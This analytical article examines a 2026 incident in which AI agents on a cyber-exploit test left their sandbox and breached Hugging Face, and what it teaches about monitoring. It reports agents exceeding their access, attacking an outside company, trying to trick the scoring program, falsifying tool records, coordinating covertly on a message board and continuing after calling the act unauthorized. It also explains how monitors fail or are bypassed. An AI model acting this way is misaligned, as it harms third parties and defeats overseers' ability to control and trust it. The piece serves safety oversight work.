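The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests because they would have hidden what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that block requests, but not to remove monitoring, which doesn't affect the score unless staff stop the run.

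The test also looked safer than it was. It had no customers, the agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. But this estimate of the risk depended on whether a software sandbox could contain agents whose task was to break software.

The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have identified the unsolved tasks in advance and monitored the agents working on them, though it had no obvious reason to expect such a large difference.

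### Who noticed the attack

In its technical report, OpenAI describes several alarms before the attack:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alarm follows the failure of a shared software service; responders find that agents had taken control of it |
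| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research group METR with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source nine days after they first extracted private information from Hugging Face's servers.

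A later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems set off the alarm on 19 July. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alarm would not have sounded, and OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the alarms that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Ending the tests after the June or 5 July alarm would probably have prevented the attack. The leaders of the July response did not understand the significance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. More monitors would not have solved this part of the problem, because staff received alarms but let the tests continue or restart.

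### Monitoring a group of agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to trick the scoring program into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that METR could trace to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A reviewer who looked at only one of those runs might see just an agent that had broken its own test environment.

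A monitor that combines information from many agents can detect a pattern that is too weak to see in any one of them. Suppose a company runs 10,000 isolated agents, and on a normal day 1% of them save an odd file in a shared store. An alarm for each file would sound about 100 times a day, and staff would soon ignore it. But if the agents act independently, the daily total will usually stay between 80 and 120. If another 50 agents begin leaving messages for one another in the store, the total rises to about 150, which would almost never happen by chance. The total could also rise for a harmless reason, such as a failed download that sends every agent looking for an alternative.

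A monitor could instead look for contact between agents that should be isolated. It would need to cover more than the methods already seen, since the agents found a new way to leave messages after OpenAI rebuilt the shared service. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment, including by trying to communicate between isolated tasks.

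In July, monitors of single agents would also have found many warning signs, because many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. But such monitors could have missed how many agents were involved. Staff who see one agent leave a note may reasonably let a test continue, but they would have much less reason to do so if they knew that hundreds of agents were exchanging stolen passwords.

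### Broader coverage since July

After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring models' reasoning whenever they are connected to tools. In August it required this monitoring for training runs and tests that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI also required GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, to pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company. By November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools and most other deployments, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

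OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The new monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, the alarm that led to the agents' discovery came eleven and a half days after they had returned to the internet. The improvement is very large, but the September case is only one incident, described by the company itself.

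OpenAI's replay of the July incident is weaker evidence because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring techniques. In the replay, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face, but a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had blocked internet access and repaired flaws that its own agents had found.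 OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star", and by November it said it had introduced safety cases.

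A safety case for ExploitGym would have required an explanation of why the test didn't need monitoring of the agents' reasoning. In June, the explanation would probably have been that the sandbox kept the agents isolated, and reviewers might well have accepted it. Safety cases are more useful when they also describe what would happen if the main safeguard failed.

A surprise like this is a strong argument for broad coverage. Because of its estimate, OpenAI had no reasoning monitor on the source of the failure, which is the most damaging mistake in the worked example at the start. Even a fairly weak monitor on every kind of work would have reduced the damage, provided that staff acted on its alarms.

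Broad coverage also means more false alarms. If a test launches 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for 0.1% of them, staff get 30 false alerts, each with a 30-minute limit. They could combine related alerts, but they might then dismiss a real one along with the rest.

### More coverage and more kinds of monitor

Putting one monitor on more workloads does not protect against common-cause failure. Suppose a company has ten equally risky workloads. Its reasoning monitor catches 90% of failures where it runs, and a network monitor independently catches 60%. The company then switches to a model that writes less about its intentions, and the reasoning monitor's catch rate falls to 45%.

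| Monitors | Failures caught with the old model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor on five workloads | 45% | 22.5% |
| Reasoning monitor on all ten | 90% | 45% |
| Reasoning monitor on five, network monitor on all ten | 78% | 69% |
| Both on all ten | 96% | 78% |

Extending the reasoning monitor to every workload helps most while the reasoning remains informative. When the reasoning stops being informative, the monitor becomes weaker on every workload at once. Staff might not notice, because a monitor that misses more failures also raises fewer alarms.

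OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, and says it evaluates this during training and before deployment. In July, the agents' reasoning was very informative. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, but METR found that they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning itself. In that case, the monitors could lose much of their value if training began to reward reasoning that merely looked innocent.

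Agents can falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false tool records, in which the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately read, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use different logs. A reasoning monitor could still have caught the agents planning these changes, so checking both reasoning and action records is useful.

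Monitoring also depends on the choice of reviewer. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, using about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that its account was misleading. OpenAI's reviewer models may have similar blind spots if they are closely related to the agents they monitor.

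Business Today lists different kinds of monitor in OpenAI's current system: probes that read a model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and tool use, and agents that investigate whole transcripts. If the later stages see only what the probes flag, they can't catch what the probes miss. The first screen limits Anthropic's two-stage design in the same way. OpenAI is also adding network and computer sensors that don't depend on written reasoning. Conventional monitoring of this kind raised all three alarms between 27 June and 19 July.

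Several monitors can fail together if agents can stop their actions from reaching any of them. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

### What a pause cannot undo

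A pause prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs after the alarm of 19 July and blocked the test completely on 20 July. On 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI blocked the test. The agents had already downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but it could not undo the copying.

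The long-running model's GitHub post shows the same limit on a smaller scale. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method. OpenAI acknowledges that six successive record-setting entries cited the post.

A rollback can also restore the wrong layer. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which removed the message board and the agents' access. But the rebuild did not change what the research model had learned in training while the board and internet access existed, and the model's agents created another board within three days.

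To undo that as well, OpenAI would have needed a saved version of the model from before the behavior developed. Choosing one would have been difficult because the first known message dates from 12 May, but an agent had already written an unexpected file to the service on 20 April. The most serious forms of unauthorized communication also became more common as a training run progressed.
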